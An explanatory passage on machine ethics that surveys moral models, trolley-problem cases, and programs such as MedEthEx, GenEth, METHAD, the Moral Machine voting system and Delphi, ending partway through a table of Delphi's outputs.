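# Machine ethics: can a self-correcting moral model follow human intuitions and still decide new dilemmas?

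## What is a moral model, and what is it asked to do?

Machine ethics is a field, shared between AI research and philosophy, that studies how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. Computer ethics, by contrast, traditionally concerns how people use computers. Much of the work in machine ethics consists of building moral models, which are procedures that take the facts of a situation and return a moral verdict, such as "wrong" or "permissible". A moral model may be a single written rule, a computer program or a neural network trained on thousands of examples. Philosophers used such models on paper long before anyone programmed one, and ran into several of the difficulties that programmers now face.

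### Models and moral laws

In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Powers defines a moral model by its input, descriptive facts, and its output, predictions about moral facts. Descriptive facts are those we can state without moral vocabulary: a trolley is out of control, five people are on the track, a switch is within reach. Moral facts concern what a person may, must or must not do.

A moral law takes the same input as a moral model. On the standard philosophical account, a law that lying is wrong would, together with the facts that make a statement a lie, make the statement wrong and explain why. Even a perfect model would only show its user which acts are wrong, without making them wrong or explaining why. Powers compares moral models to the fluid mosaic model of the cell membrane, which allows accurate predictions about what can enter a cell but is not a law of nature.

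A model may therefore simplify, and even be false in places, and still be useful. For example, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that in fact produces the most good. Since nobody can know all the consequences in advance, the utilitarian might use the rule "choose the act with the best foreseeable consequences" as a model of the law. Tossing a coin to decide whether to throw the switch would not count as a model, because it settles what to do without predicting what is right. Powers assumes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Someone who doubts this can keep the same input and output, but needs another account of what makes a verdict correct.

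### Intuitions, considered judgments and principles

Each data point for a moral model pairs a described case with the verdict that somebody thinks it deserves. Many of these verdicts are intuitions. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan uses "moral intuition" to mean a moral judgment that does not result from inferential reasoning. Such a judgment need not be quick, since a person may study a complicated case at length and still not derive the answer from anything else.

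A considered judgment has to be made in the right circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* takes the conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Unlike an intuition, a considered judgment may rest on inference. The conditions don't restrict the content of the judgment, so a person can meet all of them and still be badly wrong.

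A principle is a general statement that settles many cases by naming the features that matter. Considered judgments can be just as general ("slavery is unjust"), but they are what a person actually believes, while a principle is proposed as a compact way to represent those beliefs.

### The switch and the footbridge

Two imaginary cases have become the standard test material. They derive from a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. As Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge who could save five hostages by having an innocent man executed. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the puzzle the form that most later writers use.

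In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, beside a very large man. Pushing him off would stop the trolley and save the five, but kill him. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch. She reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said the push was impermissible. The puzzle is to explain why these judgments differ when acting kills one person and saves five in both cases.

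Opinion outside philosophy departments is less uniform. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and support was higher for the switch in every country. The participants were self-selected, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. The researchers also asked what the man in the picture *should* do, whereas Thomson asked what he *may* do. Even so, the answers to the footbridge case were far from unanimous.

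### Three demands on a model

Fidelity is how closely a model's verdicts agree with people's judgments, so it depends on whose judgments are used. In the trolley data, the verdict would be against the push if the model matched Thomson, but narrowly in favor of it if the model matched the average visitor to the website.

Consistency means that verdicts and principles do not contradict one another, and that cases with no morally relevant difference get the same verdict. As an example of inconsistency, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe someone who disapproves of killing a bald person but approves of killing an otherwise similar person who is not bald.

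The remaining demand is for defensible verdicts in cases that nobody has yet judged.

Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. The rule "permit whatever leaves the fewest people dead" is consistent and decides every case where the deaths can be counted, but it permits the push in the footbridge case, which Thomson judges wrong. A list of verdicts ("switch: permissible; footbridge: wrong") reproduces Thomson's judgments but can't decide a third case. The list may also be inconsistent, because its two verdicts are compatible only if some morally relevant feature separates the cases, and the list includes no such feature.

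Awad and colleagues describe two features that could distinguish the cases. The first is that the large man's death is the means of saving the five, while the workman's death is a side effect. The second is that the push requires personal force against the victim, while the switch does not. A principle based on either feature fits both cases, so choosing between the two principles requires further cases, and Thomson supplies several.

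In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the one heavy workman. Her test for whether a rescuer uses a person is whether the rescue would fail if that person vanished just beforehand. The bystander who turns the trolley therefore uses the workman, just as a surgeon uses a healthy patient whose organs he takes to save five others. Yet Thomson judges that the bystander may turn the trolley, because an extra stretch of track can hardly make a major moral difference. In the website data, 72% agreed with the sacrifice. In another variant, the large man is leaning on a low handrail, and wobbling the rail will tip him off the bridge. Thomson thinks this is no better than pushing him, even though nobody touches him.

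| Principle | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Handrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit whatever leaves the fewest dead | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Never kill one to avoid letting five die | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Never use a person as a means | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Never use personal force on a victim | permissible | permissible | wrong | permissible |
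| Redirect a threat from five to one only by means that infringe no right of the one | permissible | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Thomson's own judgments | permissible | permissible | wrong | wrong |

Only Thomson's own principle, about redirecting threats, matches her judgments on all four cases. She argues that toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, but turning a trolley onto another track does not. She then imagines a bystander who must trespass on the workman's land to reach the switch. Others told her that he clearly may, so she considers counting only infringements of especially stringent rights. Each such repair makes the principle fit the judgments better but also makes it longer, and it risks overfitting, which means matching the known judgments so closely, errors included, that predictions on new cases get worse.

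### Held-out cases and new cases

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on data they kept out of its training. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe how this might work for morality. Participants would write and judge a large stock of scenarios, the model would train on 90% of them, and the researchers would check its predictions on the remaining 10%, the held-out cases. These cases are new to the model, but they come from the same people and the same stock as the training scenarios.

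A new case, in the stricter sense, differs in kind from anything the model was built on. If a model has trained on hundreds of variants of the switch and the footbridge, with different numbers of workmen and different vehicles, a switch case with seven workmen is held out but not new. The loop case is new because the person is used as a means without being pushed, whereas in the training data the two always went together. A model could score perfectly on every held-out variant even though the data didn't show which of the two features matters. For some new cases, people may not have any intuitions yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the moral dimensions of generative AI as a subject on which a person may have had no prior judgments, and so may have a principle to apply before having any intuition.

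Even the ordinary test, checking a model against withheld data, may be hard to apply in ethics. Powers doubts that there are enough good moral data to set some aside, and sees no obvious way to choose which.

### Three forms of self-correction

Self-correction means revising verdicts, principles or accepted data when they conflict. The word covers three operations that differ a good deal in difficulty.

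One form of self-correction is removing contradictions among the model's own verdicts. If a program returns "permissible" for the switch case and "wrong" for the same case with the workman's name changed, it can detect the contradiction without outside input. However, the contradiction does not show which verdict to give up, and a model with no contradictions can still be wrong in every verdict.

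Another task is to revise a principle after new human judgments come in. Thomson does this when she considers the ban on using people, finds that it forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, and looks for a different principle. In this task, the judgments take priority over the principle when the two conflict.

The most ambitious operation is rejecting some of the judgments that the model learned from. Thomson eventually did this too. In a later argument, which Oxford University Press summarises for students, the bystander has a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto himself. Giving his life would be admirable, but morality does not require it. If he is unwilling to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice the workman instead. And if he may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he has three options, it seems that he may not do so when he has only two. Thomson concluded that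 throwing the switch is impermissible after all, which leaves no difference between the cases to explain. Lillehammer notes that other philosophers remain unpersuaded, including William FitzPatrick, who argues that she should not have changed her mind.

To do the same, a learning system would have to override its own training data for a reason. Moral philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other, in which either may be revised.

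### Predicting judgments and saying what is right

A moral model's output can be read in two ways. On the descriptive reading, "wrong" means "people would judge this wrong", which a survey can confirm or refute. On the normative reading, it means that the act is wrong, whatever people think. Powers's definition is normative, but most trained systems learn from records of what people judged. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that the kind of system they describe can predict which acts people will condemn without revealing why people condemn them, "much less why they are wrong".

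A perfect descriptive model would also reproduce people's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias as sources of error, and give the example of a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. They propose an intermediate target: predicting what people would judge if they were free of those influences. People already cite these influences when they criticise one another's judgments, so the correction relies on standards they accept. The result is still a prediction about human judgment, though, and informed, impartial people might share an error that is not on the list.

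### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A machine can behave acceptably without containing a moral model. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, calls such machines implicit ethical agents. Examples are cash machines that pay out the right amount and aircraft devices that warn the pilot of approaching ground. Their designers settled the ethics beforehand and built in the result. An explicit ethical agent has general principles that it adjusts to varied situations, and it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness and free will. Moor thought one could test an explicit agent by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it for justifications, and he preferred justifications because people so often disagree. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he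 allows that an explicit agent may only act *as if* it had principles, and that its difference from an implicit one may sometimes be a matter of degree. A trained network could therefore count as an explicit agent even if nobody can point to a stated rule in it.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

In a top-down approach, the builder chooses moral principles and the machine applies them to the facts. People can inspect the reasoning, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard choosing the principles as the approach's biggest problem, since moral theories disagree about what they should be. A machine told to bring about the best consequences needs information about everyone affected, far into the future. Absolute rules, such as a ban on lying even to save a friend from a murderer, are simpler to program but lead to verdicts that most people reject. The philosopher W. D. Ross avoided absolutes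 with a list of seven duties, including fidelity, justice and beneficence, each of which can override another. A program based on these duties needs a way to decide which one prevails and precise definitions of vague terms such as "justice".

Bottom-up builders begin with examples of moral judgments and let the machine find the pattern. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine perhaps a thousand participants, each describing about a hundred moral problems in their own words and judging a hundred of other people's. Nobody has to pick a moral theory, but the program needs a lot of data because it cannot assume in advance that any word is irrelevant. It is also hard to see how the program reaches its verdicts, which matters when lives depend on them. This opacity is harder to fix than the need for data, which is less of an obstacle than it was in 2021 because language models (AI systems trained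 to predict text) have already learned from enormous quantities of writing.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a hybrid model that draws on both sources to judge who should receive a scarce kidney. They use surveys and experiments to find the features that people regard as morally relevant, then apply machine learning to judgments described in terms of those features. Transplant centres mostly consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Many of the people surveyed also wanted them to consider the number of dependents, a record of violent crime, or misbehaviour that caused the disease. People recognise these features, so the model's reasons are easier to follow. However, the choice of features now depends partly on public opinion, and those the public added are among the most disputed.

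## Can a program learn moral principles from a few expert judgments?

Suppose a programmer wants to build a program that advises hospital staff, and starts with the rules "do not harm the patient" and "respect the patient's decisions". The first rule is hard to apply because an injection hurts, a drug that saves a life may cause weeks of nausea, and leaving a patient untreated may do more damage than either. If a patient refuses a drug that would save his life, the two rules conflict, and nothing in them determines which should take priority.

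### Why hand-written rules stall

One remedy for conflicting rules is to rank them. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a care robot that answers calls from three patients and sometimes has to recharge. A robot that maximised expected utility might leave a patient who needs resuscitation so that it has enough power for later emergencies. The researchers argue that people who saw this would not trust the robot. They want designers to write explicit moral principles and sort them into strictly ranked classes. The ranking settles conflicts between classes, but always in the same way.

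A single rule avoids such conflicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The theory is consistent and always gives an answer, but Jeremy's programmers moved on from it because it could permit killing one person to save five.

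Vagueness is harder to remove. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Arvan presents a trilemma about how much freedom a machine should have to interpret moral words. If programmers define these words strictly, the machine will apply the definitions mechanically, in ways most people would reject as immoral. His example is from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a man instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower.

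If programmers instead let the machine choose among interpretations, it may choose one that excuses abhorrent behaviour. Philosophers disagree about Kant's demand that we treat people as ends. Some take it to require treatment that people actually consent to, others treatment that they could consent to, or would rationally agree to from an impartial standpoint. If the machine learns the meanings from human behaviour, it will also learn from theft and murder, and a more capable machine may commit such wrongs on a larger scale.

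The films illustrate these dangers but don't show how likely they are. A strict definition may do little harm in a narrow enough domain. Arvan's main example is GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts. Learning from ethicists makes it less likely to copy crimes, but somebody still has to interpret the words.

### Ross's duties

Ross, who published his seven duties in 1930, called them prima facie duties: we should try to meet each one, but a stronger duty can override it on a particular occasion. Anderson and colleagues list them:

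- fidelity: keep your promises
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve
- beneficence: bring about the most good
- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson give an example in which the duties of fidelity, beneficence and gratitude conflict. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift, adding that you owe her a favour. Ross's only advice for such conflicts was to use intuition. The Andersons reply that people may have no intuition about a case, or different ones, and tend to favour whichever duty suits them. They wanted a program to find the missing decision procedure. In their hybrid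 method, philosophers supply the duties and examples show which duty prevails.

### Scoring a patient's refusal

MedEthEx, the program Anderson and colleagues described in 2006, handles one type of dilemma. If a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the worker accept that decision or try again to change the patient's mind?

Three duties apply here. Nonmaleficence and beneficence come from Ross, and respect for autonomy comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. That book's fourth principle, justice, plays no part in this dilemma. Each action receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, while trying again always scores −1. A fully autonomous decision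 rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The researchers trained the program on four cases. A patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. The last patient has a large benign growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple surgery, and his doctor believes the reason is depression.

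The scores below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column gives the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | Accept | Try again | Ethicists' verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Symptom relief | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
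| Facial surgery | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

No fixed ranking of the three duties reproduces these verdicts, because autonomy outweighs the other two in the antibiotic case but they outweigh it in the chemotherapy case.

Giving each duty a weight and adding up the results also fails. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, all positive. The antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*), so *a* must be more than a third larger than *n* + *b*, but the chemotherapy verdict requires *a* to be smaller than *n* + *b*. Anderson and colleagues therefore rejected weights in general as too crude for relations between duties. However, the proof depends on the scale. Suitable weights would exist if a fully autonomous refusal scored, say, +8 instead of +2.

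### From four verdicts to a rule

Inductive logic programming is a machine-learning method that produces logical rules instead of numerical weights. It starts from examples of a relation, each marked true or false, and looks for "if" clauses that cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. In MedEthEx the relation is "supersedes", which means one action is ethically preferable to another. The four verdicts give four true examples, and swapping the two actions in each gives four false ones.

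Each clause sets a minimum for the difference on each duty. Leaving out minimums so low that they exclude nothing, the program found that an action supersedes the alternative if any of these holds:

- the difference on autonomy is at least 3
- the difference is at least −1 on nonmaleficence, −3 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy
- the difference is at least 1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy
- the difference is at least 3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy

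Under this principle, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The researchers believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments.

The rule also covers cases outside the training set, such as a variant of the antibiotic case in which the patient again refuses on religious grounds but the likely complications are not severe. In Anderson and Anderson's scoring, accepting gets −1, −1, +2 and trying again gets +1, +1, −1. The differences are −2, −2 and +3, so the first clause applies and the worker should accept.

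The scoring scheme allows 18 cases, which combine two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit. The program learned from four cases and decided the other 14, all correctly in its builders' view. This is a modest result, partly because one clause of its rule, learned from the antibiotic case, decides all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. The 14 held-out cases also aren't new kinds of dilemma, since they combine the same three duties on the same scale. The right answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the result shows that the rule extends those judgments as its builders would have.

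The rule depends on the four verdicts and also on the learning program's bias towards clauses that constrain as few duties as possible. If the third clause also required a difference of at least 1 on beneficence, the rule would still fit all four training cases, but it would give no answer in two of the 18. In both, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving his life.

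People make much of the moral judgment when they assign the scores. Suppose the man with the facial growth has come to a settled view of his life and is not depressed. Accepting his refusal would then score +2 on autonomy instead of +1, the difference would rise to 3, and the verdict would change from "try again" to "accept". Deciding whether he is depressed or resigned is the hard part of the case, and a person has to do it before the program can start. MedEthEx helps by asking questions that draw on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma. These questions make the scoring more uniform, but they also mean that the builders have fixed an interpretation of "autonomous" in advance, which is the strict option in Arvan's trilemma.

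### When a new verdict contradicts the rule

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties, so the Andersons built a more general program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), that builds up its list from cases. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features and gives a verdict. The program then infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. The Andersons demonstrate it with a car that can take control from its driver.

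In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to get round an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should leave him alone. The features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Both options score the same on the first two, and leaving him alone scores 2 points more on autonomy. GenEth begins with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, then raises the minimum differences until the rule no longer covers the false example. The final rule has one condition, that the difference on autonomy must be at least −1.

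In the next case, a driver weaves in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. The existing rule depends only on autonomy, so it gives the opposite verdict. GenEth returns to its starting rule and raises the minimums again, but no single clause fits both cases, so it adds a second. Under the resulting rule, which matches both verdicts, an action is preferable if it does better on staying in lane by at least 1, or if its differences on staying in lane and on autonomy are both at least −1.

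No such adjustment is possible when an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, because no rule about those scores can match both. GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ either in an unlisted feature or in the degree of a listed one, by too little for the scale to show. The ethicist then has to supply the feature or widen the scale. The ethicist added keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to the list of features as early as the third case, in which a driver is speeding to a hospital.

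GenEth therefore carries out one of the three forms of self-correction, revising a principle after new human judgments. The Andersons say that Rawls's reflective equilibrium inspired their method, but in reflective equilibrium people may revise their judgments as well as their principles. A user of GenEth can edit or delete a case, but nothing in the program itself gives grounds for rejecting one. With enough extra features, the program could make almost any set of verdicts consistent, including mistaken ones, so it could easily overfit.

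A rule that agrees with its training cases can still contradict itself on other cases. After six driving cases, GenEth produced a rule with five clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better on staying in lane by at least 1, and another makes it preferable if it does better on preventing imminent harm by at least 1. If a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a pedestrian, taking control from him would mean steering back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the rule makes each option preferable to the other. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases cannot cover every interaction. A seventh verdict would fix this contradiction, but someone would have to think of the case first.

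### Testing the rules on ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered reminders to take medication, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question.

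Two features of the test inflate the figure. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so agreement on them mainly shows that other ethicists share the trainer's judgments. One of the five ethicists was also the project's own, and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. This is still high, but it comes from four people and mostly from training cases.

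The disagreements were most frequent over refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. The Andersons had begun with medical ethics partly because they thought experts agreed more there than elsewhere. In their 2014 paper, they describe this dilemma as ethically sensitive and an unlikely task for an autonomous system.

### Do expert intuitions validate a principle?

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that even if the duties are the right ones and every ethicist gives the same verdicts, the method gives no grounds for thinking the learned rule is correct. They call the method one of the better attempts to avoid inferring what is right from mere facts about what people think, and consider two ways to defend it.

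One defence of learning from experts is that their intuitions are likely to match valid moral principles. But to check this, we would need to identify those principles without relying on experts, and then we might as well program them directly. The other defence adopts Ross's view that careful reflection lets people discern right and wrong, somewhat as they perceive basic truths of logic. Kim and colleagues find these supposed moral properties mysterious, and see no way to apply the theory when thoughtful experts disagree.

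In *Taking Principles Seriously*, a later version of the argument, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add evidence about the experts. They cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable as other people's to bias and irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases. If principles are needed to evaluate the training data, then learning them from that data would be "viciously circular". They propose starting from principles of generalisation, utility and autonomy that are justified independently in moral theory, and using machine learning only to establish the facts needed to apply them.

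The objection is convincing against the claim that fitting experts' verdicts proves a rule correct, but less so against the more modest claim that the program made explicit a principle experts already accept. Kim and colleagues' alternative also faces disagreement, because philosophers dispute principles as well as cases. Arvan's rival readings of Kant are an example. Kim and colleagues do not defend their chosen principles in the paper, but refer readers to the philosophical literature for the arguments.

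In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons had already considered what to do if experts disagree. They argue that people overlook how much agreement exists because they concentrate on contentious issues such as abortion. Putting a dispute into features and scores may resolve it, or at least show whether the ethicists see different features, score them differently or give them different weight. Where disagreement remains, they say, machines should not act, even if this means we cannot use them as some would like. They repeat the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), recommending that humans be kept in the loop when there is no agreement on the ethics.

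This is a sensible limit on what a machine may do, but it addresses only disagreement among experts, who can also agree and be wrong. The Andersons cite slavery as a subject on which a moral consensus has emerged that did not exist before, and a program trained in an earlier period might have found plenty of agreement that slavery was acceptable. The policy also restricts what such a program can contribute to new cases. Ethicists can check all 18 combinations in MedEthEx beforehand, but when a case differs in kind from the training examples, someone must ask them whether they agree about it, and their answers already decide the case.

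### What became of the systems

The Andersons reused the MedEthEx principle in EthEl, a prototype for the care of elderly people. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. Reporting replaces the "try again" option in MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson (2018) published a journal version of *GenEth*, thirteen years after the first MedEthEx paper. The programs are now mainly of historical interest. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that MedEthEx was the only earlier attempt they knew of to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics, and that it never got beyond an early prototype.

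Meier and colleagues tried the same project using a different technique. Their program, METHAD, covers a range of clinical dilemmas, including treatment of minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of care. It uses the same three duties and also leaves out justice, because people don't agree on a single theory of fair distribution. The researchers chose a small network over logical rules, which use true and false values and would become long and convoluted with so many interacting factors. The network has 21 nodes with readable labels, such as "autonomy", and the researchers trained the strength of the 54 connections between them.

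METHAD was trained and tested on 69 cases from the clinical ethics literature. Where a source gave no preferred solution, the project's ethics team specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD agreed with these answers in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the held-out ones, a gap that suggests some overfitting.

The network consistently erred on competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment. On a scale from 0 (strongly against treating) to 1 (strongly for), its recommendations for these patients were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects had coincided with treatment, and the network had difficulty learning that a patient's autonomy can override these benefits. MedEthEx had learned this from one example, because a logical clause can make a single duty decisive. Meier and colleagues reduced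 the error by adding more training cases in which autonomy is decisive.

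## How well do models trained on many people's judgments handle unseen cases?

MedEthEx and METHAD learned from small sets of cases judged by experts. Other researchers have collected millions of judgments from the public. More data lets a program cover more situations, but it still has to judge situations that the data doesn't include.

### A vote on accidents nobody has judged

Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each dilemma offers two outcomes, such as hitting the pedestrians ahead or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers, and a session contains 13 dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 visitors to build a program that decides on the visitors' behalf. The researchers proposed voting because philosophers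 have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down. The program learns a model of each voter and counts the models' predictions as votes, because a car can't poll the public before a crash and the public has never considered most of the accidents a car might face.

The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs, and one gives the total. The other two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. For each visitor, the program estimates 23 weights for how much each number matters to that person. To score an outcome, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results.

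People don't always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model adds random variation from a normal distribution (the bell curve). If *w* is a visitor's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are the lists of numbers for two outcomes, then

probability of choosing *x* over *z* = Φ(*w* · (*x* − *z*))

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The program picks the weights that make the visitor's recorded choices most probable.

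It then averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. In a new dilemma, it scores each outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome wins, or at least ties for first, under most familiar voting rules if the voters' preferences vary as the averaged model predicts. The proof covers any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking.

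The averaged model also avoids an inconsistency that can arise under the Borda count, where an option earns a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half in the order *y, w, x, u, v*. Option *x* wins, but if *u* and *v* drop out, *y* wins, although nobody has changed their mind about *x* and *y*. This can't happen with the averaged model, because an outcome's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

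The researchers compared the averaged model's choices on 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a Borda count among the individual voter models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The researchers call this accuracy, but it shows only that averaging loses little information, not that the voter models match people's judgments. They couldn't check the final verdicts against the real voters, because nobody had asked all 1.3 million about the same dilemma.

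Noothigattu and colleagues could run that check on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the right winner in 84.3% of trials, and with 100 comparisons in 92.4%. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 23 weights the program had to estimate. The researchers concede that this may be too few for accurate individual models, but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. They also describe a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared organisations that might receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

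The Moral Machine program can decide between any two groups made up of its 20 character types, including groups that no visitor saw. However, its formula is a simple sum, so a fifth child counts as much as the first, and crossing illegally counts as much against a child as against an adult. If people don't judge this way, collecting more votes won't fix the formula. The program also can't represent a swerve that would *probably* kill the passengers, because the 23 numbers leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone would have to add a number for probability and collect new votes.

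### Who wins when a program averages preferences

A journalist writing The Outline's *What would the average human do?* asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers, whom the program would kill in a series of dilemmas. It would run over one person instead of two, a criminal instead of a non-criminal, and a homeless person instead of someone with a home. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that crowdsourcing makes a program ethical or unethical "in the same way that large numbers of people" are. Germany had just issued guidelines that forbid self-driving cars to choose victims by age, gender or disability, so the program weighs features a regulator had already ruled out. Procaccia replied that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for use.

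Averaging also makes the result depend on how strongly people express their preferences. Suppose 60% of voters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −2. The average is −0.2, so the minority wins. If the voters realise this and all exaggerate to the end of the scale, the majority wins. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this problem for two groups who report their weights directly. Averaging gives them a reason to misreport, and whenever their strategies are stable (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority group gets its way in every case. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would remove the reason to exaggerate, but then two identical accidents could get different verdicts.

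Noothigattu and colleagues describe the system's decisions as "credible" but, as Kim and colleagues point out, never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### Delphi and its textbook

Moral Machine covers one kind of accident, while Delphi, a program from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, accepts almost any situation described in a short phrase. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday life. They compiled it from four existing datasets, one of which supplied about 1.5 million of the judgments. The annotators were paid online crowdworkers, most of them educated, white and American.

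The 1.7 million entries don't each represent a separate human decision, because the researchers' software generated many of them from a smaller number of human statements. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to say that doing so is rude, and labelled the new statement as one to disagree with. It also combined actions with contexts and turned statements into questions.

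Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that another team had trained further on common-sense questions. They chose UNICORN because moral judgments often depend on facts about the world, such as what happens when a child touches an electric socket with a coin. The common-sense training made little difference, and a version of Delphi built directly on T5-11B scored almost the same.

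Delphi returns a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual. Users can also enter a moral statement, and Delphi then agrees or disagrees with it. These are some of its outputs:

| Situation | Output |
|---|---|
| killing a bear | it's wrong |
| killing a bear to save a child | it's okay |
| killing a bear to please a child | it's wrong |
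| throwing a ball | it's okay |
| throwing a metal ball | it's dangerous |
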